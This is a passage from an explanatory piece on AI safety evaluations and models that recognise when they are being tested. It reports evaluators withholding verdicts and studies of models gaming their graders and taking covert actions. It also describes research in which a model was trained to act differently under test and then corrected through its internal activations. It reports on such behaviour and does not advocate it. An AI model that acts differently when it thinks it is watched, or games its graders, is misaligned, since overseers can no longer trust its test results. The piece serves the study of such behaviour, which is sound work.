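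Evaluators have started to treat test recognition as a reason to withhold a verdict. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Scheming research*, its list of studies and assessments. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an evaluator that declined because the model appeared to recognize the test. In May, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test recognition it had seen. In July, it published a study finding that companies' RL training makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

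Researchers can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations, as OpenAI did, and by reporting how recognizable each test is. They can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and it may not work on models that weren't built to show the problem.

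An audit should consider whether the model recognized its tests, as well as how the researchers chose the environments. A safety paper should report how often this recognition happened and whether the model behaved differently when it did. The OpenAI and Apollo study addresses both points, and its results support the strong claim that the training made covert actions much rarer in the 26 named evaluations. They don't show how rare covert actions are when the model believes nobody is checking.
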